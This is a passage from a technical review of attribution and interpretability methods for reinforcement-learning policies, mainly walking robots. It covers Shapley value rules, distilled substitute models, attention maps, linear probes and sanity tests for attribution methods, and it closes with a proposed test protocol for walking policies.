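Shapley values depend on what the analyst assumes about missing readings. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a vehicle at a junction, where a road sign gives a direction and a distance. They imagine two agents that both turn right when they see the whole sign. The first follows the direction and chooses at random without it. The second turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance. The direction and distance have Shapley values of 0.5 and 0 for the first agent's probability of turning right, but 0.25 each for the second's. The values differ only because the agents act differently when part of the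 sign is missing.

Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional rule, which averages the policy's output over the visited states that match the known readings. They prove that this average is the closest to the original policy, in mean squared error, of all policies that receive only those readings. The marginal rule is the unconditional rule described earlier, with the missing readings drawn from a recording. Beechey and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that most earlier studies of reinforcement learning used the marginal rule by default, because a popular software package offers only that rule.

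A causal rule uses the values that the missing readings would take if an experimenter set the known ones. Setting a cause changes its effects, but setting an effect does not change its causes. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas compared causal and marginal Shapley values in 2022 for a robot that moves a lever. To see why the answers differ, suppose a policy receives the previous torque at a joint and the joint's velocity, which that torque produces. In suitable units the two readings are always equal, they average zero, and both are now 1. One policy outputs the torque reading and another outputs the velocity reading:

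| Reading the policy outputs | Rule | Torque's score | Velocity's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | Marginal | 1 | 0 |
| Torque | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Torque | Causal | 1 | 0 |
| Velocity | Marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Velocity | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Velocity | Causal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The causal rule credits the torque in the second policy because the torque produced the velocity, even though the network ignores the torque reading. It gives the velocity no credit in the first policy because changing a velocity cannot change the torque that came before it. The rule helps trace a command back to a physical event, but it requires a causal model of the robot.

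### An action, a predicted return or actual performance

Shapley values can explain any number that depends on the inputs. Beechey and colleagues (2023) distinguish the agent's action, its predicted return and its actual performance. The return is the total future reward. Many training algorithms, including PPO, train a second network, called the critic, to predict it.

Their examples show how much these explanations can differ. In a small grid world, moving north is the best action in all four squares. The predicted return is 8 in the two southern squares and 9 in the two northern ones, so the prediction is 8.5, the average, when the position is unknown. In a southern square, learning the north-south coordinate lowers the prediction to 8, which gives that coordinate a score of −0.5. The coordinate contributes nothing to actual performance, because the agent moves north with or without it.

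The opposite happens in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is always zero and every square of the board gets an attribution score of zero. But the squares holding the opponent's two marks in a row contribute to the agent's performance, because it needs to see them to block the third.

Attributions for joint targets explain a policy's actions. Explaining a robot's walking performance requires hiding readings and letting the simulation continue, as in the ablation experiments. Beechey and colleagues define a local version, which hides readings only in one particular state, and a global version, which hides them in every state. The local version suits board games better than robots, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. It would lose its readings for a single control step, and with a stable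 gait it would usually recover. Hiding readings for a whole gait phase, as Kim and Park did for phases of an arm's task, seems a better compromise.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computation by training one network to estimate the output for any subset of inputs and another to predict the Shapley values. Explaining a new state then takes a single pass. In a code-breaking game with eight inputs and 53 states, the mean squared errors were below 0.01. Training also converged in versions with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, where exact values take too much computation to calculate for comparison. All these tasks have discrete states. Beechey and Şimşek say that a key challenge for continuous states is estimating how often the policy visits each state.

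Li and colleagues have used Shapley values in training simulated walkers. They score each reading's contribution to the critic's predicted return and turn the scores into weights w for measuring how similar two states s and s′ are:

similarity = exp(−½ Σᵢ wᵢ (sᵢ − s′ᵢ)²)

The policy chooses its actions by comparing the current state with stored ones, so readings with high scores influence the comparison more. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged benchmark, the average return was 279 with marginal Shapley values, 276 with conditional ones and 265 with equal weights. The standard deviations ranged from 7 to 30, so the benefit is modest. On the four-legged Ant, every version of the method levelled off between 950 and 980, with or without Shapley values, while a standard algorithm with neural networks reached 3,764.

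The rule for missing readings seems to matter here too. On BipedalWalker, the marginal scores were near zero except for a few readings such as the body's velocity and the joint speeds. The conditional scores were spread more widely, over the hips, knees, body angle and leg contacts. Part of this difference could come from training, because a separate agent was trained with each rule. Neither set of scores directly shows what the walker responds to. Forward speed predicts a high return in a task that rewards progress, even if the policy ignores its speed reading.

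### Readable substitutes

A policy's formula would be the best explanation if it were short enough to read. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) tried to replace neural policies for the simulated Unitree A1 with three kinds of simpler model. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Additive models add up one curve for each input, plus some terms that depend on two inputs. Symbolic formulas combine the inputs with operations such as addition, multiplication and sine.

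Fitting a substitute to a recording of the original policy often fails, because small errors take the robot into states the recording does not contain. Acero and Li therefore let the substitute control the robot during data collection. The original policy took over at regular intervals, on every step at first and on every eighth step by the end. They labelled each state with the action the original would have taken, and refitted the substitute after each episode. Ten minutes of simulated walking per gait was enough, compared with 205 hours for training each original policy.

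| Substitute | R² over four gaits | Result when it controlled the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.954 to 0.986 | Completed the test episodes |
| Additive models | 0.964 to 0.991 | Completed the test episodes |
| Symbolic formulas | 0.656 to 0.733 | Failed after a couple of gait cycles |

The formulas' failure shows that a model fitted only to recordings can miss something essential. On the A1, a model that explained about 70% of the variance in the actions could not keep the robot walking. The additive models that Yasui and colleagues fitted to HalfCheetah had R² values as low as 0.61.

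The working substitutes show more than a gradient does, because an engineer can plot a whole curve instead of a slope at one point. In the additive model for trotting, one term of the left front hip's target depends on the right hind thigh's previous target and current angle. This term is near zero unless the two have opposite signs. It raises the hip target when the previous target is positive and the angle is negative, and lowers it when the signs are reversed. Acero and Li compare this to a signed "exclusive or". The term may also respond to the load on the joint, which could be inferred from the same two quantities in Bhatt and colleagues' humanoid.

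In the boosted trees, the previous action is the most important input for most joints. Signals that mark the stage of the gait also rank high, but joint angles reach the top three only occasionally. Yu and colleagues found joint positions among the most important inputs on the same model of robot, but their policy did not receive its previous action.

The previous action's high rank may reflect the fitting as much as the policy. A joint target usually changes little in 20 milliseconds, so a model can greatly reduce its error by starting from the previous target. Acero and Li could check this by reporting the R² of a baseline that repeats the previous action.

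The boosted trees and the additive models also rank the inputs differently, although both predict the actions accurately and can make the robot walk. Acero and Li conclude that importance depends on the type of model, but some of the disagreement could come from measuring importance differently in each. At least one of the rankings must differ from the original network's, and Acero and Li do not compute the network's gradients to see which is closer.

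Because sensors provide overlapping information, a substitute can also walk as well as the original while relying on different readings. The difference might appear only when a sensor fails. In Acero and Li's tests, the boosted trees for the walking gait received over 10% more reward than the original policy, so they are evidently not an exact copy.

An engineer who deploys the substitute avoids this problem, because the readable model is then the actual controller. Someone who wants to explain the original network should remove the same inputs from both controllers and compare the results. In two Atari games and a simple physics task, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) calculates Shapley values for the original network and uses them to help explain the trees and linear models fitted to that network's actions. This approach is riskier because the values may not apply to those models.

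### Integrated gradients on a learned reward

*Infer and Adapt*, by Wu, Gu and colleagues, also explains a substitute for the original network. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, to train a neural network that rewards a simulated Cassie for walking as an expert policy does. The paper applies integrated gradients to this network, so they explain a reward instead of an action.

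Wu and colleagues got no meaningful result when they applied integrated gradients directly to this reward network, which they put down to the network's strong nonlinearity. They therefore trained a second network to predict the same rewards, with positive weights so that its output never falls when an input rises. They also gave it quantities they thought relevant to walking, such as foot forces. The four highest-scoring inputs were the sideways velocity of the centre of mass, the forward tilt of the pelvis, and the forces on the left and right feet.

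These scores are hard to apply to the original reward. The original network receives joint positions, joint velocities, the motion to imitate and the action, but no foot forces, so a high score for foot force can show only that force helps the second network predict the reward. The positive weights also limit which rewards can be expressed. A reward for a level pelvis should fall whether the pelvis tilts forwards or backwards, and a function that only rises with the tilt angle cannot do this. The analyst would first have to convert the angle into a distance from level.

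Wu and colleagues then tested whether the analysis was useful. Adding the learned reward to a simple hand-written one raised Cassie's walking speed on gravel from 0.41 to 0.91 metres a second, but the robot drifted sideways and hopped. Adding terms for the orientation and tilt of the pelvis and for the velocity of the centre of mass reduced both faults. The improvement shows that these terms help, but to show that the ranking was right, they would also have to try low-ranked terms. Even a correct ranking would explain what the reward favours, not which sensors the policy uses.

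### Attention weights on a terrain map

Some walking policies have attention weights, like the velocity estimator in *GAIT*. The weights require no extra computation and are easy to display. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) uses an attention layer for an ANYmal quadruped and a two-legged robot, the LimX TRON1. The policy receives a grid of ground heights. One part of the network computes local features for each point of the grid, and another condenses them into global features of the whole terrain. The global features and the robot's body readings determine the attention weights on the local features.

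Zhang and colleagues call the result interpretable and say the layer focuses on important areas of the terrain. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier encoder by He and colleagues as attending to areas associated with future footholds. Maps of the weights can make such descriptions convincing, since anyone can see whether the highlighted points lie where a foot is about to land.

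A high attention weight does not guarantee a large effect on the robot's joint targets. Suppose two map points have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and after later layers each unit of weight adds 0.01 radians to a joint target for the first point and 0.5 radians for the second. The first point then contributes 0.009 radians and the second 0.05. In a standard attention layer the weights also add up to one, so some points receive weight even on flat ground where none of them matters.

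In Zhang and colleagues' design, the global features carry terrain information directly to the later layers as well as setting the attention weights, so a point with almost no attention weight can still change the joint targets. The gradient of a joint target with respect to each ground height includes both routes, so comparing it with the attention weights would be an easy check on them. In simulation, an experimenter could also raise the map by a few centimetres at high-weight points, then at low-weight ones, and see which change moves the feet more. Zhang and colleagues show that their encoder performs better than the earlier one, but that result does not establish that its weights identify the terrain that matters.

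Attention weights also cover only what passes through the attention layer, so in this policy they can be used to compare one patch of ground with another, but not with a joint angle.

### Decoding quantities from the network's layers

Attribution methods can score only the inputs a policy receives. A blind robot on stairs receives no slope reading, but its network may compute the slope from the motion of the legs. Researchers can test for such quantities with a linear probe, which is a linear regression that predicts a physical quantity from the activations in one layer.

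Pan and colleagues used probes on a humanoid policy without terrain sensors. The policy combines 50 readings and commands with a recurrent memory. During training, an extra branch learned to reconstruct the body's velocity, a noise-free observation and 54 ground heights at the next step. This branch does not feed the controller, and the deployed policy runs without it.

After training, they froze the policy and fitted probes to three successive layers, using separate simulated environments for fitting and testing. At the last layer before the action, the probes predicted the true values with these R² scores. The table also gives the scores for predicting the extra branch's own estimates:

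| Quantity | Input to the policy? | R², true value | R², branch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action | Yes | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Linear velocity of the body | No | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Forward slope of the ground | No | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Ground heights | No | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Joint velocities | Yes | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Angular velocity of the body | Yes | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The slope is easier to decode than the angular velocity, although only the angular velocity is an input. This is good evidence that terrain information reaches the last layer, but it does not show that the policy uses that information. Suppose one signal in a layer sets a joint target and another equals the slope. A probe would recover the slope perfectly, even though changing the second signal has no effect on the target.

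The last hidden layer of Pan and colleagues' policy could carry a lot of such unused information. It has 128 signals, and the policy has 13 joint targets. If the output layer is linear, as is usual, the targets can respond to at most 13 independent combinations of those signals, so at least 115 independent directions have no effect on the action.

Pan and colleagues emphasize most that the information survives two layers that the reconstruction task does not train directly. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because wide layers can pass on much of what they receive even when later layers don't need it. The slope also affects the robot's posture, so a probe might recover the slope from signals that serve only to coordinate the legs. Probing a policy trained without the reconstruction task would show how much of the terrain information that task adds.

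The policy reached harder terrain in training than the best competing policy without terrain sensors. Its average terrain level peaked at 5.54, compared with 4.82. As with the velocity estimates in Wang and colleagues' humanoid, this suggests that the extra training signal helps the policy learn.

A low R² is also ambiguous. A linear probe will do poorly if the network encodes a quantity nonlinearly or keeps only the part of it that matters for balance.

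Decoding is more informative when it tracks an estimate through an event. When the humanoid's foot first hit a stair, the reconstruction branch estimated a slope of 0.175 radians, although the true slope was about 0.3. The estimate rose above 0.5 radians within 0.42 seconds, then approached the true value after the robot had a foot on the first step, a gradual revision that no attribution could show.

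To test whether the policy uses the slope estimate to control the feet, an experimenter could leave the stairs in place and shift the last layer's activations along the probe's direction until the decoded slope matched flat ground. If the robot then lifted its feet less, the policy would be using the slope information. The experimenter could predict the immediate effect before running the simulation by computing the gradient of each joint target along the same direction.

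## Tests of the attribution methods themselves

An attribution method returns a score for every input, even if the scores have little to do with what the network learned. Researchers therefore test the methods in situations where they know how faithful scores should behave. Most of these tests involve image classifiers, games or artificial time series, and some apply to walking policies better than others.

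### Scrambling the trained weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If replacing the weights with random numbers hardly changes the attributions, the attributions cannot describe what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test of attributions for image classifiers. They randomised one layer or block after another, starting at the output, until the whole network was random, and compared the attributions with the original ones at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared their attributions with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

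Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depends on whether the scores keep their signs. In a large image classifier, the rank correlation between signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation between absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input's value, while integrated gradients uses the input's difference from the reference, and randomizing the weights changes neither of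 these factors.

This is a problem for robots because sensor rankings usually ignore the signs of the attributions. In an earlier example, a knee was at 1.6 radians and the forward tilt was 0.10. If a linear policy's weights are all drawn at random from the same normal distribution around zero, the knee outranks the tilt 96% of the time with an all-zero reference input, although the policy has learned nothing. With the stride average as the reference, the knee is 0.10 from its reference value and the tilt is 0.07 from its own, and the knee ranks higher 61% of the time. Yu and colleagues' ranking for the A1 quadruped used absolute values and an all-zero reference, and it put joint positions among the top inputs. Scrambling that policy's weights would show how much of the ranking comes from the inputs alone.

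Later work found that the test's outcome also depends on how the analyst runs it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both guided backpropagation and plain gradients then passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because some structure from the input survives when the top layers are random. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of a classifier left a new method's scores with a rank correlation of about 1.00, but another similarity measure fell to around 0.5, so the same maps could pass or fail depending on the measure.

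The test in *GeoXplain* (2026) is the closest parallel to a walking policy, because the network it examines, the Aurora weather model, predicts continuous quantities such as temperature. The researchers randomized the model's layers progressively from output to input. The attributions weakened as more layers were randomized and collapsed completely once the input layers were random too. The researchers repeated the full randomization with five random seeds for each of three target regions. They rightly regard passing this test as necessary but not sufficient, since plain gradients pass easily yet can still be a poor guide to what happens when an input changes by a realistic amount.

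### Deleting the top-ranked pixels and retraining

If a classifier's accuracy drops sharply when its top-ranked pixels are deleted, the ranking may be right, or the altered images may be too unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated these explanations by retraining. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and trained five new networks on each altered dataset. If the ranking is good, removing the top-ranked pixels should make the new networks much less accurate.

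The unfamiliarity of the altered images had a large effect on accuracy. Deleting 90% of the pixels at random cut accuracy on the ImageNet photographs from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with retraining. Deleting the pixels that gradients or integrated gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy less than deleting random ones. Averaging the scores over 15 noisy copies of each image did not help, but squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance, produced rankings far better than random.

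*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, new version presented at a 2026 workshop) found that this test and its successor, ROAD, are biased towards blurry attributions. This bias may explain some of the advantage of the squared scores, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that those scores tend to remove whole objects. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, found that the results of deletion tests also depend on the replacement values and on how many pixels are deleted together.

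For a robot, the equivalent of a blurry map is a ranking that gives similar scores to sensors with overlapping information. Deleting joint positions and foot positions together removes most of the direct information about leg posture, whereas deleting joint positions and a body reading leaves that information available through the feet. A ranking with joint and foot positions at the top would therefore look better after retraining than one with joint positions and the body reading at the top, even if the original policy ignored foot positions.

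Unlike this test, Yu and colleagues' retraining test removed the same inputs at every control step. If they had deleted the top-ranked readings separately at each step, the pattern of gaps could have revealed the gait phase to the new policy. Something similar may have happened with the images, where the shape of the deleted area can reveal the object.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

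Researchers often use saliency maps to explain an agent's strategy, which is a stronger claim than saying that certain pixels affect its next action. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about Atari agents that relied on saliency maps. Of these, 40 were proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

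The researchers then tested three such explanations with a version of the games that let them move objects and still produce a valid screen. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and saliency is high around the tunnel where the ball has broken through. To test the popular explanation that the agent aims at tunnels, the researchers moved the bricks sideways. The saliency around the tunnel changed, and moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern.

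In the maze game Amidar, measurements showed almost no relation between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although nearby enemies had seemed more salient. The displayed score had high saliency. Freezing the score, counting it down or setting it to random values harmed the agent's play to different degrees but barely changed the saliency. The correlations between the changes in play and the changes in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it.

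These results are stronger evidence against the explanations than against the maps. The network may respond to a tunnel in one place but not in another, in which case the change in saliency is correct. The Amidar agent also played worse when the highlighted score changed, so the score affected its play, but the maps did not predict by how much.

Lee and colleagues' explanation of the ANYmal foot-lifting reflex resembles the tunnel claim. It relies on the saliency of stored joint readings after one collision of the left front foot. A quadruped is nearly symmetrical, so an experimenter could put the same step in front of the right foot and check whether the right leg's readings then have high saliency. Moving the step in the simulator, unlike editing the readings directly, keeps all the sensor readings consistent with each other.

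Some recent work on game agents builds such checks into the explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) trains three policies with different rewards for Crafter, an open-world game. It treats attributions as possibly noisy evidence and edits of the game state as reliable evidence, because the edits show what the policy actually decides. It then scores each explanation by whether a language model can use it to predict the policy's decision in a new state. For a walking policy, an analyst can make a numerical prediction by multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the observation, then compare the result with the actual change in the action.

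Researchers can also test the methods on a system they already understand completely. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) offers a differentiable model of the game console for this purpose. In robotics, a hand-written walking controller with known feedback gains could be used the same way.

### Planted signals in a sensor history

For policies with memory, attributions also need to identify which reading mattered and when. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested this on 70 artificial datasets in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. A typical sample was a grid of 50 signals over 50 time steps. In a small region of the grid, the researchers added a constant for one class and subtracted it for the other. They trained several kinds of network to over 95% accuracy and checked whether the attributions highlighted the altered region.

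The methods often found the right time steps but not the right signals. When one signal scored high at a time step, almost all the others at that step did too. The kind of network affected the results more than the attribution method did. For one standard recurrent network, masking the top-ranked entries did not clearly reduce accuracy more than masking random ones.

The ANYmal policy processes its memory with a temporal convolutional network. When Ismail and colleagues tested saliency maps on this kind of network, the maps identified important moments better than important signals. Their results therefore give more support to Lee and colleagues' finding that the collision measurements mattered than to their finding about which leg's readings mattered. However, the left front leg's readings stood out from the others at the same moment, so the ANYmal map does not show the usual fault of highlighting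 all signals at a moment alike.

A planted signal shows what a network could use, which may differ from what it does use. If a trained network also responds to a useless signal next to the planted one, a high gradient for that signal is correct. Ismail and colleagues partly allowed for this by replacing the highlighted entries with fresh background values and measuring how much accuracy fell. But the methods whose highlighted entries caused the largest drops when replaced were often among the worst at locating the planted region.

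Their remedy first masks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole saliency map changes. Where the change exceeds a threshold, it then masks each signal separately and multiplies the time step's score by the signal's score. This greatly improved the maps. For ANYmal's memory of 100 time steps with 60 signals each, the first step would take 100 extra maps, and the second would take 600 if ten time steps passed the threshold. This is feasible for a few chosen moments, but masking a time step breaks its relation to its neighbours.

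Better tools for such tests have since appeared. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses a score that approaches 1 for perfect attributions and is negative for those worse than random. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that plants the signals and records where they are. Both are designed for classification, so a robotics researcher would have to plant the signal in the walking simulator instead.

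### Questions that complete methods cannot answer

Suppose a joint target depends only on body roll, which is now 0.2 radians, and the reference input is zero. By completeness, the attribution of roll must equal the change in the target between 0 and 0.2 radians, however the target varies in between. Consider three policies. Policy A's target rises steadily with roll. Policy B's rises until 0.15 radians and then falls. Policy C's is the same as A's above 0.15 radians but is lower at zero.

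| Policy | Target at zero roll | Target at 0.2 | Integrated gradient | Slope at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A and B have the same attribution but react to further roll in opposite directions. A and C react identically but have different attributions.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Given an input, a range around its current value, and two ways the output might behave within that range, such as rising or falling, no rule based only on the attributions can reliably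 tell which behaviour the network has. Any such rule's worst-case success rates for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem requires the reference input, or at least some of the reference inputs if there are several, to lie outside the chosen range. It also requires networks flexible enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with a bent line outside it, which ordinary ReLU networks are. The proof keeps the behaviour inside the range fixed and bends the function outside it until the attribution reaches any desired value, so the attribution provides no information about what happens inside.

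This result describes the worst case among all networks that meet these conditions, and training may produce only the better-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one input by up to 10% of its range and tested whether each attribution method could predict if the output would rise with that input and if the output was sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients were sometimes much better on the tabular data, which resembles a robot's observations more than images do.

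The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient always correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input.

How small is small enough depends on the network. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the function can behave on other inputs. The paper proves that a gradient is uninformative if the function could be any differentiable function, because the function can bend immediately away from the input where the gradient was computed. The same is true of any finite number of gradients. But gradients become informative if the function has low slopes and curvature. For example, if the slope of the target with respect to roll is 0.5 and changes by at most 2 per radian,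 an extra 0.1 radians of roll raises the target by 0.04 to 0.06.

Walking policies may fare better here than most networks, because engineers often train them to move smoothly. Xie and colleagues penalised large Jacobian entries directly. But these penalties apply only to states the robot visits in training, and a ReLU network can still have sharp kinks.

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to query the network directly by changing the input and running the network again. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of input. If n random trials cover a range of width δ, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is at least

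1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect the effect of one input with a probability of 92%. For ten inputs that vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 trials give a probability of over 90%. On Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's network of roughly 200,000 weights, that many trials would take about four billion multiplications, which a graphics card can do in well under a second. But the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody could search all 65 inputs of that policy together.

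In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different limit, which concerns retraining. If two inputs are interchangeable, some training runs produce a model that relies more on the first, and others produce one that relies more on the second. A ranking of the two inputs must therefore change between runs, report a tie, or be wrong for some of the models. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and recommend averaging over at least 25 models.

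A robot's left and right knees are interchangeable in this sense. Joint positions and foot positions are not fully interchangeable, since joint positions ranked near the top in all of Yu and colleagues' training runs. An average over 25 policies would describe the training method rather than the one policy that controls the robot. Training those policies would also take 400 hours, at the 16 hours per policy that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz report.

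### A test protocol for a walking policy

The following checks combine these tests with the removal experiments on walking robots. Three of them seem to have no published locomotion studies.

| Check | Result to expect from faithful attributions | Locomotion studies |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble the weights | The sensor ranking changes | None known |
| Plant an input of known effect | Its score matches the effect | None known |
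| Train several policies | Changes in the ranking match changes in the policies | Yu and colleagues |
| Vary the reference input | The ranking changes only as the comparison does | None known |
| Remove inputs in simulation | High-ranked inputs usually matter more | Rush and colleagues |

A robot with scrambled policy weights falls immediately, so the analyst should compute attributions for both the trained and scrambled policies on the same recording of the trained policy. The comparison should include the final percentages for each sensor group, because averaging and clipping can themselves produce a ranking.

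An engineer could test an attribution method by training two policies that both receive a commanded body height and a commanded turning rate, and rewarding each policy for following only one of them. If the commands change at random times, no other reading can reveal a new value in advance, so each policy must use the command that affects its reward and can ignore the other. The engineer can then change a command in recorded observations, measure its true effect on every joint target, and compare that effect with the attributions. To test a policy's memory, the command could be a brief pulse that calls for a higher step half a second later. Adding a known term to a trained policy's output would be a weak test, because integrated gradients recovers any separate term exactly.

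Yu and colleagues' repeated training runs largely cover the third check. Five policies would be a reasonable minimum for a new robot. If the ranking changes between policies, the analyst should test each policy directly, since the policies may really differ.

The reference inputs should include a recorded standing pose, the stride average and a sample of visited states. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a related test by Kindermans and colleagues, which shifts an input by a constant and adjusts the network to keep its output the same. Integrated gradients passes only if the analyst shifts the reference input too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item reporting checklist that includes the reference input and the path, so that others can repeat the calculation.

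For the last check, Rush and colleagues compared removal with attributions for only one hip torque. A fuller test would combine all 12 outputs, try several replacement values, and record how each replacement changes the immediate action. If the attributions predict that change but not whether the robot falls, they may be right about the network, and the difference probably comes from the body's dynamics.
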